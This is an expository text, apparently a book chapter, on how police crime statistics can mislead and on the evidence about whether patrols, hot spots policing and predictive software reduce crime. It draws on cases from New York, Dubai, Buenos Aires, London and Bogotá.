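Suppose a neighbourhood has 100 crimes a month and the police record 30 of them. The police then increase patrols, which keeps some offenders away, and crime falls to 80 a month. But officers now come across more offences themselves, and residents who see them every day mention crimes they would not have phoned in, so the share recorded rises from 30% to 45%, or 36 crimes. Recorded crime has risen by 20% even though actual crime has fallen by 20%.

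Recorded crime is the number of crimes multiplied by the share that police record. In the example, crime fell from 100 to 80 while the share recorded rose from 30% to 45%, so recorded crime rose from 30 to 36. With 80 crimes, any share above 37.5% would have produced an apparent increase. Recorded crime can also fall when actual crime rises. If crime had risen to 120 but residents had called the police less often and the share had dropped to 20%, police would have recorded only 24 crimes. Recorded figures alone are therefore a poor guide to the effect of police on crime.

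The risk is greater for some offences than for others. If police already record 75% of car thefts, that share can rise by at most a third, so a fall in car theft of more than a quarter will always show up in the records. If they record only 25% of another kind of theft, the recorded figure could quadruple with no increase in thefts. Police record only a tiny share of drug possession offences, so that figure could rise many times over in the same way.

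### Pressure on the figures

According to Richardson and colleagues, the pressure of CompStat meetings in New York made commanders want low counts of the serious crimes reported to the FBI and high counts of arrests and summonses, which made the police look in control of the streets. Some precinct commanders went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints, and some officers planted drugs on innocent people or falsified records to meet quotas.

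An officer can also improve the figures by downgrading a crime, which means recording it as a less serious offence. In New York, theft generally becomes a felony when the goods are worth more than $1,000. If the officer values a stolen $1,200 laptop at $900, the theft is recorded as a misdemeanour and drops out of the major crime total.

John Eterno, a criminologist and retired New York police captain, and his colleague Eli Silverman surveyed retired senior officers. More than a hundred said that pressure to reduce crime every year had led some supervisors to manipulate the statistics. Adrian Schoolcraft, a serving officer in Brooklyn, secretly taped his superiors, and Morganteen (2013), a reporter for The New York World, writes that Schoolcraft suffered retribution for trying to expose downgrading. Commissioner Ray Kelly ordered an outside review in early 2011.

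The reviewers, former federal prosecutors, examined the department's own audits from 2009 to 2011. DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013) reports that they found thousands of downgraded crimes but still called the audit programme "robust" and "professional". They recommended a formal system of external review and more accountability for "egregious" errors, and Kelly said the department would adopt stricter audits. We cannot tell from the number of downgraded reports how many were deliberate, since officers also misread the rules. The retired officers' answers show that manipulation happened, but not how much of New York's fall in crime it accounts for.

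The argument over New York's figures has continued. Hall (2026) warned in *Reality Check*, published in the policy journal Vital City, that the city's numbers change after their first release and that crime may be worse than first announced. In September 2026 the City Council called in police officials to answer questions about how they collect and audit the data (ABC7 New York, *NYC Council to question NYPD on how crime data is collected*, 2026). The department had just announced a 6.6% fall in major crime for August.

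Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, which concealed a 7% rise in violent crime. The error came to light in 2015, after the department had begun using PredPol. Richardson and colleagues found no evidence on whether the software used those records.

In December 2025, the mayor of Washington, D.C., asked the city's inspector general to look into allegations that police were downgrading crimes. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) describes a department with few ways of catching the practice. In 2013 the department closed the independent unit that checked crime reports, and never replaced it. The records system lacked basic controls over who could change an entry, and the division responsible for internal risks had never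 examined the accuracy of crime reports. The inspectors tested these safeguards but left it to other investigations to determine whether anyone had downgraded crimes. The police accepted all five recommendations and set up a data integrity office, but declined to let it review how the separate emergency call centre first classifies calls.

Crime totals can differ even when police classify crimes honestly. Washington's public database showed 126 homicides for 2025 and the FBI's showed 116. The inspectors consider each figure correct under that database's rules. An assault with pepper spray may be a simple assault under the city's law and an aggravated one under the FBI's definitions.

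### Recording in England and Wales

In 2014 the police inspectorate for England and Wales took samples of calls and other reports from every force and checked whether police had recorded the crimes. Its report, *Crime-recording: making the victim count*, estimated that police failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. The shortfall was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. Inspectors blamed much of this on poor supervision and weak knowledge of the rules, and also found that pressure from targets had affected recording in some forces. Earlier that year the UK Statistics Authority had withdrawn its quality mark from police crime figures.

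Repeated inspections followed, and by the early 2020s the inspectorate estimated that police recorded about 92% of reported crimes. Over the same years recorded violence more than doubled, while the national crime survey showed no such rise. The extra records came largely from better recording and from new and broader offence categories. Inspections raised the count nationally, much as patrols did in the worked example. A forecasting program trained on those years without an adjustment would have treated better recording as a rise in violence. In 2023 the Home Office relaxed the rules so that officers usually record only the main offence in an incident, which lowers the count again.

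Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation in which PredPol's Jeffrey Brantingham tested how misrecording affects a forecasting model. He removed between 2% and 20% of crimes from a real dataset to imitate downgrading, then added the same percentages to imitate the opposite. Adding 10% was enough to shift the model's parameters by more than one standard deviation, while downgrading had to be substantial to do so. This suggests that a few careless reports will not ruin a forecast. But a precinct commander who discourages complaints removes crimes from the records of one area only, which can lower that area's boxes in the ranking even if the citywide parameters hardly move.

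### Records from unlawful policing

Richardson and colleagues studied "dirty data", their term for police records produced or influenced by corrupt, biased or unlawful practices, including false arrests, planted evidence and manipulated statistics. They found thirteen places where the police had developed or used forecasting systems around the time that government investigations, court rulings or settlements documented such practices. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct was available to the forecasting system. In the other four, the evidence was inconclusive.

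Their three case studies differ in how much they prove. In Chicago, the record of abuse includes a 2015 report by the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois that found many police stops were unlawful and officers stopped Black residents disproportionately. The city also ran a list that scored people on their risk of involvement in a shooting, partly from arrest records. The article's abstract states that dirty data was "ingested directly" into the system, but the body refers only to "strong evidence to suggest" it. In New Orleans, federal investigators had found widespread misconduct and the forecasting work had gone on largely out of public view. The article infers an extremely high likelihood that some dirty data was used there. In Maricopa County, Arizona, a federal court ruled in 2013 that the sheriff's office had racially profiled Latino drivers. The article claims only an extremely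 high risk for any system that uses the county's data, including those in neighbouring areas that share it.

The study documents the misconduct and its overlap with forecasting, but the effect on the forecasts is an inference. It doesn't compare any system's output with and without the suspect records, so it can't show how many patrols or names those records changed. The researchers could hardly have run that test, because police departments and vendors had not published the data or the models. The thirteen places also came from a search for known misconduct, so the nine can't be used to estimate how common the problem is elsewhere. Dirty data don't always draw in more police, either. As the article acknowledges, a precinct that hides serious crime may end up with too few.

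### How far better data answer the criticism

Defenders of crime data reply that police record serious and insured crimes more reliably than minor ones. The survey's figures on reporting support them, as police learned of 75% of crimes involving a firearm in 2024, about the same share as for car theft. *When Crime Statistics Diverge* (Lauritsen and Lopez, 2025) finds that police records and the survey show similar long-term trends for serious violence, car theft and burglary. *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* (Lohr, 2025) finds that the FBI's rate of serious violence was close to the survey's rate of violence reported to police in most years from 2000 to 2019.

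The two sources agree less well over short periods. Between 2020 and 2022 the survey's rate of serious violence rose by 75% and the police rate by about 5%, although the pandemic had disrupted the survey's interviews in 2020. Both sources showed falls in 2025, but the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) reports falls of 9.3% in violent crime and 12.4% in property crime, while the survey's new questionnaire shows falls of 25% in serious violence and 19% in property crime. Forecasts also need police records that accurately show how crime differs from street to street, and national totals cannot establish that. Only 41% of burglaries, a main target of forecasting software, are reported. This undercount would distort the ranking of streets if the reporting rate differed between districts, but not if it were the same everywhere.

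Vendors also reply that they leave out the records most open to police discretion. PredPol excluded drug offences and traffic citations for this reason, and Azavea stated that HunchLab would not use arrests or other data about people. This is a safeguard, since a program that ignores drug offences will not send officers back to a place because they found cannabis on a teenager there during a patrol directed by the forecast. It does not help with systems that score individuals from their arrests, as Chicago's did.

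Richardson and colleagues object that officers use discretion over far more than drugs, including whether to write up an incident as a crime. For minor disorder, HunchLab's makers tended to avoid this problem by using calls from the public instead of police reports. But those calls depend on who chooses to phone and about whom, and a National Academies panel concluded in 2018 that it was still an open question whether they carry a racial bias.

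## Why can a correlation between police deployment and crime mislead?

Commanders send officers where they expect trouble, so places with many officers tend to have a lot of crime. Anyone who simply compares the two may conclude that patrols are useless or even harmful. This problem is called reverse causation, because crime influences deployment as well as being influenced by it, and it would remain even if every crime were recorded.

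Suppose a town has two areas. Without patrols, area A would have 100 crimes a month and area B would have 40. The commander sends 20 patrols to A and 8 to B, and each patrol prevents two crimes a month.

| | Area A | Area B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crimes without patrols | 100 | 40 |
| Patrols | 20 | 8 |
| Crimes prevented | 40 | 16 |
| Crimes that happen | 60 | 24 |

Suppose a commander assigns one patrol for every five crimes expected in an area, and each patrol prevents two. If Area A has 12 more patrols than another area, it would have had 60 more crimes without any patrols, and it has 36 more with them. A researcher who can see only the patrols and the crimes that happen will find three more crimes per extra patrol, even though patrols reduce crime. Under this rule, the comparison can never show that reduction, because a patrol can't prevent more than the five expected crimes it was assigned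 for.

Researchers could avoid this mistake by comparing areas with the same expected crime, but nobody records that number. Population, income and last year's crime are imperfect substitutes because they miss other things a commander may know when deploying officers, such as that a gang feud has just started.

The same pattern appears in real data. *Panic on the Streets of London* (Draca, Machin and Witt, 2008) compared 42 police forces in England and Wales and found that a force with 10% more officers per head had about 8% more crime. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) cites a 1988 survey of 22 papers, 18 of which found either that more police went with more crime or no relationship. Some criminologists took such results at face value. Carl Klockars compared routine patrol to having firefighters drive around in fire engines to fight fires.

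### Picking a hot spot after a bad month

Suppose a town has 100 blocks and each averages four burglaries a month. By chance alone, about two blocks will have nine or more in a given month. If the commander sends patrols to a block that has just had nine, it will probably have about four the next month, even if the patrols have no effect. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

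Real blocks differ, so a block with nine burglaries is probably worse than most. If its long-run average is six and the patrols cut that to five, the force will see a fall from nine to five, or 44%, but the patrols caused only the fall from six to five, or 17%.

The problem is worst when police choose small places on the basis of short periods, because chance accounts for more of the differences between them. Choosing blocks from a year or more of records reduces it. A better solution is to list all the high-crime blocks and patrol only some, chosen at random. Crime on the unpatrolled blocks will also drift back towards its average, so any larger fall on the patrolled blocks is evidence that the patrols worked.

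### New York after CompStat

Murders in New York had already fallen for three years in a row when the police introduced CompStat in 1994, and they then fell much faster. But crime was falling across the United States in the 1990s, including in cities with quite different policing. If we only compare New York's murders before and after 1994, we attribute the whole fall to CompStat, including the part that matched the national trend.

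In *Did Ceasefire, Compstat, and Exile Reduce Homicide?*, Rosenfeld, Fornango and Baumer (2005) compared homicide trends in the 95 largest US cities from 1992 to 2001, allowing for other influences such as male unemployment and family income. They found that New York's trend was consistent with those of other large cities.

That is evidence against a large effect on homicide, but it doesn't rule out a modest one, which would be hard to detect in a single city. It also doesn't show whether CompStat reduced burglary or car theft. Results from comparisons of cities that did and did not adopt similar systems range from a modest fall in crime to more minor arrests and no effect on serious crime. New York also hired thousands of officers in the 1990s, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the meetings from that of a bigger force.

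Homicides fell by 12% in New York in 2023, but they also fell by 12% across a sample of 175 large US cities, according to Vital City's *A Safer City and Nation, With Asterisks*. Vital City's *Historic Declines, Contested Borders* summarises an essay by Marcos Soler, who points out that gun violence and homicide in New York have since reached historic lows, while total reported crime remains about 45% above its 2017 to 2019 low. The police used CompStat throughout, so the system alone can't explain both outcomes.

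### A 25% fall in Dubai

Ignesa, a mapping and forecasting software company, supplies crime forecasts to the Dubai police. Computer Weekly's *Predictive analytics in policing* reports that after the system's introduction, "alarming" crime, which includes violent crime, fell 25% in the year to the first quarter of 2023, and less serious crime fell 7.1%.

The figures match those that Dubai Police presented at a performance meeting, which Gulf News' *Dubai Police records show decline in crime rates in the city* (2023) reported on. They compare the first quarter of 2023 with the same quarter of 2022, but not with another city or a part of Dubai where the forecasts weren't used. Gulf News also mentions a 97% rise in "known reports" but does not explain the term.

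It is also unclear when the "before" period ended. Dubai Police launched crime prediction software in December 2016, according to Emirates 24/7's *Dubai Police unveils crime prediction software* (2016). Another company, Space Imaging Middle East, made that software, and the head of its mapping division at the time, Spandan Kar, is now Ignesa's chief executive. If forecasting began in 2016, both quarters came after it.

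Crime reports in Dubai were also already falling. Criminal reports fell 31.2% in 2021, which the police credited to 14 "innovative projects" (Dubai Eye's *Dubai records significant drop in crime rate*). Gulf News' *Dubai records 68% drop in crime reports* covers the first quarter of 2022, the baseline for the 25% claim. Over the whole of 2022, reports fell 63.2%, which the police chief credited to eight security projects (Gulf News' *UAE: Crime rate plummets 63% in Dubai* (2023)). If the two annual figures count the same things, criminal reports fell by about three quarters in two years. These figures cover more than "alarming" crime, but they suggest that a further fall in 2023 was likely with or without Ignesa.

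A change in the law may explain part of the earlier fall. From 2 January 2022, writing a cheque without the money to cover it was generally no longer a crime in the United Arab Emirates. Prosecutors also told Dubai's police to dismiss complaints already on file (Randeniya, *The treatment of ongoing criminal cases for bounced cheques*, 2022). In 2020, bounced cheques had made up 13,517 of the 16,289 cases that prosecutors settled out of court with fines (The National, *Dubai courts begin decriminalising cases of bounced cheques*, 2021). The police announcements do not break the fall down by offence, so the effect of the legal change is unknown. The change can't explain the 25% fall, because both quarters came after it.

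Ignesa's benchmark was ten years of figures from five countries, and only one of them, India, had cut crime by 13.7% or more. Dubai's recent record is a better guide to what would have happened there without the software. The forecasts may have helped, but the published figures can't show that they did.

### Random assignment

To measure how police affect crime, researchers need differences in deployment that did not result from expected crime. They often report the effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in crime for each 1% increase in police. An elasticity of −0.3 means 10% more police reduces crime by about 3%.

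Random assignment creates such differences directly. Suppose the commander in the invented town has 40 areas and draws lots to give 20 of them ten extra patrols each. The areas with extra patrols should then have about 20 fewer crimes each than the others, and dividing that difference by ten gives the true effect of two crimes prevented per patrol.

Trials of hot spots policing assign police deployment at random, and Blanes i Vidal and Mastrobuoni (2018) note in *Police Patrols and Crime* that these trials have often found significant effects. Their main weakness is scale, because few forces will randomize deployment in many places for long, and a small trial can easily miss a real effect.

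### Police moved by terror attacks

Sometimes an outside event moves officers for reasons unrelated to ordinary crime. Economists call this a natural experiment. On 18 July 1994 a bomb destroyed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires and killed 85 people. A week later the government posted round-the-clock guards at more than 270 Jewish and Muslim institutions across Argentina. Where the guards stood depended on the locations of synagogues and schools, not on the local rate of car theft.

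Di Tella and Schargrodsky collected nine months of car theft reports for 876 blocks in three neighbourhoods. Car theft suited the study because victims reported 87% of cases. They compared the change in thefts on guarded blocks with the change on those more than two blocks away. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of any permanent differences between the blocks and any trends they share.

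The guards reduced car theft by 0.081 cars per block per month, which was 75% of the comparison blocks' average of 0.108. They had no effect one or two blocks away. Before the attack, each block averaged about 0.31 officers at any moment, so a permanent guard roughly tripled the police presence, and the elasticity of car theft with respect to police presence was about −0.33. When the researchers tested April, May or June as false attack dates, they found no effect, as expected. However, guarding each block cost about $3,400 a month in wages and saved only about $680 worth of cars.

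The main weakness is displacement. Thieves may have moved from guarded blocks to nearby ones, which would inflate the original estimate. Donohue, Ho and Leahy, in a chapter also called *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, reanalysed the data after separating blocks within three of a guarded one from those further away. They matched guarded, near and far blocks in the same neighbourhood that had identical theft records before the attack. Thefts on near blocks rose by about 0.06 per block per month, while thefts on guarded and far blocks did not differ significantly.

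Donohue and colleagues also point out that the government banned parking outside the protected buildings and took some officers from other duties in the same neighbourhoods. They do not claim to have proved displacement. Their matched sample had only 21 guarded blocks, most of which had recorded no thefts before the attack, so guards there had little to prevent.

London provided a broader test in July 2005, when bombs exploded on three underground trains and a bus. For six weeks the Metropolitan Police concentrated officers in five central boroughs, mainly through overtime, so police hours in the other boroughs stayed about the same. Draca and colleagues had records of the hours officers worked, which the Buenos Aires study lacked. Compared with the rest of London, police hours per resident in the five boroughs rose by about 34% and crime fell by 11%, an elasticity of about −0.32. In the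 2011 version, they estimated the elasticity at −0.3 to −0.4.

The timing and the types of crime affected are consistent with police having reduced crime. Crime fell during the six-week operation, and the fall did not last after it ended. Thefts, robberies and violence fell, but burglary and vandalism, which officers posted at stations were less likely to deter, did not.

But the attacks also kept tourists away, changed how people travelled and made the public more watchful, and any of these could have reduced crime. Weekly crime figures are also volatile. When Draca and colleagues allowed each borough to have its own underlying trend, the estimated fall in crime halved, though it remained statistically significant.

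### Following individual patrols

Few police forces can put a guard on every block, so we may learn little about ordinary patrols from the terror studies. Operation Insight, which Essex Police in eastern England began in October 2013, was more typical. Every Thursday analysts drew a circle with a radius of 200 metres around each house burgled in the past week, and for seven days from Friday officers made 15-minute visits to the circles.

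Within a year, the force credited Operation Insight, which also used a trial of PredPol, with reducing house burglaries. *Predictive policing cuts burglary rates* (Jacques, 2014) reports that they fell by 9.8%, from 6,766 in the ten months to July 2013 to 6,104 in the ten months to July 2014. The article gives no figures from other forces to compare with this fall, and the chief constable also praised prompt arrests and better crime-scene work.

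Jordi Blanes i Vidal and Giovanni Mastrobuoni tested whether the extra patrols had reduced crime. Every Essex officer carried a GPS device that sent a location about every two minutes, so the researchers could calculate how long police spent in the circle around each burglary. They compared circles from the operation with circles around burglaries from the months before it began. Every circle in both groups had just had a burglary, so neither regression to the mean nor a burglar's habit of returning to the same street should distort the comparison.

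The researchers also used an arbitrary feature of the patrol schedule. A Thursday burglary led to extra patrols the next day, but a Friday burglary led to them only about a week later. Comparing the two separates the effect of the patrols from the effect of time since the burglary.

The circles received about ten more minutes of police time a day, an increase of roughly a third, and total crime did not fall. The estimate was precise enough to rule out an elasticity stronger than about −0.175, half the size found in Buenos Aires and London. A simple comparison would again have misled, because the same circle had more crime on days with more patrolling.

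The study does not measure the effect of removing police altogether or any effect after the week of patrols, and Blanes i Vidal and Mastrobuoni do not present it as an evaluation of Operation Insight. Extra patrols can also raise the share of crimes that police record, which could hide a small fall in crime. Still, the study is strong evidence that a few extra minutes of patrol in many places did not have the effect that the terror studies would predict. Blanes i Vidal and Mastrobuoni suggest that offenders notice a constant guard more than a passing car, especially after an attack.

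In Dallas, the economist Sarit Weisburd used patrol-car locations from 2009 to study what happened when officers left their beats to answer calls elsewhere. Poliscidata's *When Officers Leave, Crime Rises* summarises the result as 7% more crime for a 10% fall in police presence, about twice the effect found in London. The design assumes that the calls were unrelated to crime on the beats the officers left. If a busy evening raised crime in both places, the estimate would be too large.

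### Hiring more officers

Other studies examine what happens to crime when a city hires more police. American cities hired more officers around elections for mayor and governor, and the economist Steven Levitt used the timing of those elections to study 59 large cities from 1970 to 1992. He estimated that crime fell by 0.43% to 0.50% for each 1% increase in police. Justin McCrary later found a computing error, and the corrected estimates were not statistically significant. Elections may also change how judges, prosecutors and police behave, which could affect crime even if no officers were hired.

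William Evans and Emily Owens studied federal grants for community policing and found that the extra resources reduced crime. Draca and colleagues object that the money went to high-crime areas, so the results may still partly reflect the effect of crime on police resources.

Hiring studies also can't show whether new officers reduce crime by deterring offenders or by arresting them. This may not matter to a city council deciding on the police budget, but a chief needs to know it when deciding whether to put the recruits on patrol.

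### Checking a claim that a system cut crime

A reader can test a police force's claim by asking:

- Which offences does the figure cover, and did the law or the recording rules change between the two periods?
- Why does the comparison start where it does? Several years of monthly figures would show whether crime was already falling or the starting month was unusually bad.
- What happened in similar places without the system? For American cities, the Council on Criminal Justice's *Crime Trends in U.S. Cities* (2026) gives trends in 13 offences across 40 cities from 2018 to 2025.
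- How did the force choose the streets? If it picked the worst ones, the fair comparison is with equally bad streets that it left alone.
- Did officers go where the software sent them? Plainfield's police almost never did, so a fall in crime there could not have been due to the forecasts.
- Did crime rise on the surrounding streets?
- What would the police have done otherwise? Irene van Droffelaar of RAND Europe told Computer Weekly that any technique needs comparing with the current alternative, which is usually officers' own judgement.
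- Who did the evaluation? Police in Trafford, Birmingham and Leeds all declared their burglary-forecasting schemes successful, but Blanes i Vidal and Mastrobuoni found no credible independent evaluation of any of them, with the partial exception of Trafford's.

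## Does concentrating police on high-crime places reduce crime?

Hot spots policing is the benchmark for any forecasting system, because a force can do it with a map of last year's crimes. It relies on crime being concentrated in a few places. The College of Policing (2026), the professional body for police in England and Wales, reports that about a quarter of a city's crime happens in 1% of its places and about half in 5%. Extra officers may deter offenders in these places, or the police may change the place itself, for instance by getting the owner of a derelict building to seal it so that dealers can't hide drugs inside.

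*General Deterrent Effects of Police Patrol in Crime "Hot Spots"* (Sherman and Weisburd, 1995) reports a year-long trial at 110 hot spots in Minneapolis. Half of them, chosen at random, received about twice as much patrol as the rest. Observers checked this over 7,542 hours. The places with more patrol had 6% to 13% fewer calls to the police about crime, and the observers saw disorder there half as often.

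### The Campbell review

*Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, found 65 such studies up to early 2017, containing 78 separate tests. Twenty-seven studies were randomised trials, and the other 38 used comparison places not assigned at random. All but 14 came from the United States. The comparison places always had ordinary policing, so the studies measure the effect of extra police attention, not of having any police.

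The researchers reported noteworthy falls in crime or disorder in 62 of the 78 tests. That count doesn't show how large the falls were, so Braga and colleagues also averaged the effects from the 73 tests that had enough data. The average effect was 0.132 standard deviations, which is small by convention, and it was smaller in the randomised trials (0.109) than in the other studies (0.171).

An average like this is too high if researchers publish successful evaluations more often than unsuccessful ones. Braga and colleagues searched for unpublished reports and theses as well as journal articles, and found an average effect of 0.200 in journals and 0.060 elsewhere. They also plotted each result against its precision. Without publication bias, small, imprecise studies should scatter evenly around the average, but too few showed below-average effects. Adding 11 hypothetical studies to balance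 the plot lowered the average from 0.132 to 0.103, so publication bias seems to inflate the effect without accounting for all of it. Braga had also run three of the evaluations himself, and he and his colleagues acknowledge that he might be uncomfortable contradicting those findings.

### How big is a "small" effect?

Braga and Weisburd (2020), in *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?*, argued that measuring the effect in standard deviations had made it look trivial. They recalculated 60 of the tests using a ratio of crime counts. If crime falls from 100 to 80 in the patrolled hot spots and from 100 to 90 in the control hot spots, the ratio is (100 × 90) ÷ (80 × 100), or 1.125. The patrolled places have 80 crimes instead of the expected 90, or 11% fewer.

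The average ratio was 1.161, which is a 14% reduction in crime by Braga and Weisburd's own formula (1 ÷ 1.161 = 0.86), though they report it as 16%. The randomised tests alone had a ratio of 1.118, or 11% fewer crimes, with a margin of error from 6% to 15%.

Braga and Weisburd contrast their result with a reduction of 8.1%, which is how they interpret the older measure. That figure is probably too low, because for most studies the Campbell reviewers calculated the older measure by multiplying the logarithm of this same ratio by 0.55. A trial of foot patrols in Philadelphia, for example, has a ratio of 1.296, which is a 23% fall in violent crime, but an effect of only 0.143 standard deviations. A stricter review of 19 randomised studies, which Braga and Weisburd cite, found an average effect of about 0.05 standard deviations, or roughly 8% to 9% fewer crimes if converted back in the same way.

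Judging by the trials, a hot spot that would otherwise have 100 crimes a year would have about 90 with extra policing. Individual results vary widely. Gun crime halved in the targeted part of Kansas City, while calls to the police rose sharply in a Palos Verdes neighbourhood with a team policing project.

The effect on a whole city is smaller than the effect at the hot spots. In Jersey City, New Jersey, 56 violent hot spots made up about 6% of the city's street segments and intersections and had 24% of its assaults. Cutting assaults at those hot spots by 11% would cut the city's total by less than 3%. Braga and Weisburd estimate that treating all 56 for a year would save society $14.4 million, but the police unit in the original trial had enough staff for only 12.

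### Does crime move around the corner?

Researchers looked for displacement in 46 of the 78 tests, usually by counting crimes in the block or two around each hot spot. In 29 of the 40 tests that Braga and colleagues could average, the estimated effect was a reduction in nearby crime, known as diffusion of benefits. The average effect was a small but statistically significant reduction. Only the Philadelphia foot patrols produced significant displacement, and they still prevented more crime than they displaced. When Braga and Weisburd recalculated 26 of these tests with their ratio, the average effect was still a reduction but was no longer significant.

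Displaced crime is hard to detect, however. If ten burglaries move from one block to the 50 blocks around it, each gains an average of 0.2 burglaries, which is too few to distinguish from normal variation. If a burglar moves two miles away, a count of crime in the surrounding blocks misses those burglaries entirely.

Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019), in *Place-based interventions at scale*, report a large experiment in Bogotá, Colombia. In 2016 the city agreed to randomise policing across 1,919 street segments, each running between two intersections. Officers were to double their time on 756 of them for eight months, and satellite positioning showed that patrol time there rose from 92 minutes a day to about 169. The city also assigned 201 segments to better lighting and rubbish collection, 75 of which received the extra patrols too. It hired no extra officers, and arrests did not rise.

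The patrolled streets had 13% fewer reported crimes than the control streets, close to the average in the reviews, but the difference was not statistically significant. The dispute is about the surrounding streets. Streets within 250 metres of a patrolled segment had, on average, 0.017 more crimes each than streets further away. Across the 52,095 nearby streets, that adds up to about 870 extra crimes, compared with about 75 prevented on the patrolled streets.

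The best estimate was that the two programmes together led to 813 more crimes, or 2% of the city's total. The 95% margin of error ran from 914 fewer to 1,926 more, so the experiment did not establish that crime rose. Blattman and colleagues stressed that the experiment appeared to rule out a citywide fall of more than 2% to 3%. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) put that limit at 2% in the journal version.

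That limit is evidence against large benefits for the surrounding streets, but not against an effect on the patrolled streets themselves. At the control streets' rate, the 882 segments in the two programmes would have had about 650 crimes in eight months, less than 2% of the city's total, so eliminating all crime on them would barely have reached the limit.

The estimate of displacement also depends on method. When the researchers counted how many patrolled segments each street had nearby, instead of whether it had any, the estimate changed sign and was far from significant. Braga and colleagues objected that some treated and control segments were next to each other, which could contaminate the comparison, and that the crime categories mixed violent and property offences. Many of the streets were also not hot spots in the American sense, since the average segment had about one reported crime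 a year. On the tenth with the most crime, the patrols appeared to cut crime by about a quarter, but this was not statistically significant either.

Blattman and colleagues also questioned the precision of the estimates in earlier reviews. Of 13 displacement estimates in a previous edition of the Campbell review, eight had less than a one in a thousand probability of arising by chance, although the typical study treated fewer than 30 places. Their own experiment treated hundreds of places and never reached that precision. If the earlier studies understated their margins of error, the average across them is also less certain than it looks.

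In Bogotá, property crime appeared to move elsewhere while violent crime fell, with about 60 fewer homicides and sexual assaults across the city, or 5%. Neither change was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them was significant at the looser 10% level. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who sees a patrol can steal elsewhere, whereas a fight that officers interrupt may never resume. But *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (2024), which applies a different test to the same data, reports the opposite pattern, with some displacement of violent crime within 125 metres and none of property crime. It is therefore too early to explain the results by offenders' motives.

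### Newer trials and national programmes

In Medellín, Colombia, Collazos, García and colleagues randomly assigned 384 of 967 hot spots to six months of extra patrols (*Hot spots policing in a high crime environment*). They found no displacement of crime and estimated that car thefts fell by about 11% across the city. *Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings* (2026) reanalyses a hot spots experiment first published in 2021. The estimated effects on crime were small and not statistically significant. The results make large displacement within a kilometre unlikely but can't rule out a small amount.

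The American evidence remains more favourable. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) summarises an evaluation of a long-running programme in Dallas, where violent crime in the targeted hot spots fell by 11% in the first year with no sign of displacement. The hot spots were not assigned at random, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

Britain now funds hot spot policing nationally. The Home Office's *Hot spot policing in England and Wales, year ending March 2023* cites an earlier estimate of 7% fewer violence and robbery offences on days when officers patrolled a hot spot than on days when they didn't. Under that comparison, a robbery would count as prevented if the robber waited until the next day. The programme later expanded to all 43 territorial forces. According to Police Professional's *Forces to be given mapping technology to tackle knife crime hotspots*, a newer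 £26 million fund requires forces to draw up plans that should aim to cut knife crime by at least 33% over two years. That target is about three times the average effect in the randomised trials, although the money also pays for cameras, facial recognition and knife detectors.

### What officers do there

"Hot spots policing" says where officers go, not what they do when they arrive. About a third of the tests in the Campbell review involved problem-oriented policing, in which officers look for the cause of repeated crime in a place and try to remove it. The others mostly added patrols or enforcement. These results from the review show how much the outcomes differ:

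| Place | What officers did | Result compared with control places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peterborough, England | Patrols by unarmed support officers | 39% fewer crimes |
| Jacksonville, Florida | Saturation patrol | No significant change |
| Jacksonville, Florida | Problem-solving | 33% less street violence |
| St Louis County, Missouri | Directed patrol | 5% fewer calls to police |
| St Louis County, Missouri | Problem-solving | 7% fewer calls to police |
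| St Louis, Missouri | Patrol, with officers also starting their own enforcement | Fewer gun assaults |
| St Louis, Missouri | Patrol without it | No significant change |
| Buffalo, New York | Raids by paramilitary units | More calls and drug arrests, no significant fall in serious crime |

Across all the tests, problem-solving reduced crime by an average of about 15% and extra policing by about 12%, calculated from Braga and Weisburd's ratios, but the difference could easily be chance. Problem-solving is also difficult to sustain. In a second Philadelphia trial, officers were repeatedly called away to problems elsewhere in the city, and problem-solving had no significant effect on violence. The tactic that did work in that trial focused on known offenders, which raises separate questions about how police choose whom to target.

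In Peterborough, *"Soft" policing at hot spots* (Ariel, Weinborn and Sherman, 2016) used officers with few powers of arrest and no weapons to test whether patrols work only through the threat of immediate arrest. The large fall in crime suggests that they don't, at least in an English city. The trial was also the only one of the 65 studies with a formal cost-benefit assessment, which estimated that each pound spent on the patrols saved more than five pounds in prison costs. In St Louis, by contrast, enforcement seemed to matter, but the patrols without it did not go fully to plan, so the comparison is uncertain.

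### What it costs residents

Operation Impact, which New York began in 2003, relied heavily on stops. The police sent extra officers, many of them new recruits, to high-crime "impact zones" and encouraged them to stop and question people. John MacDonald, Jeffrey Fagan and Amanda Geller compared these zones with other blocks in the same precincts between 2004 and 2012. Total crime was 12% lower than expected in the zones, robbery 16% lower and burglary 46% lower. Recorded weapons offences rose, as one would expect when officers search more people.

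The researchers then separated the stops by the reason officers gave. Stops based on probable cause, meaning specific evidence of a crime, were associated with lower crime. But most of the increase in stops was for vaguely suspicious behaviour, and those stops had no measurable effect on crime. New York could probably have achieved most of the reduction in crime with far fewer stops.

Those stops did harm that crime figures don't include. Joscha Legewie and Fagan used school records for more than 250,000 children aged 9 to 15 to compare test scores before and after the police moved into their neighbourhoods. Black boys' scores fell, and the drop was larger for older boys. They found no clear effect on Black girls or Hispanic pupils.

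Only seven of the 65 studies in the Campbell review examined relations between police and residents, and most of those found little damage. In St Louis County, however, directed patrol temporarily reduced residents' trust in the police, while problem-solving did not. Later, residents of hot spots that received either approach were more willing to cooperate with officers than residents of the control areas. In Philadelphia, a crackdown on drug corners sent so many people to court that the number of defendants who failed to appear rose significantly.

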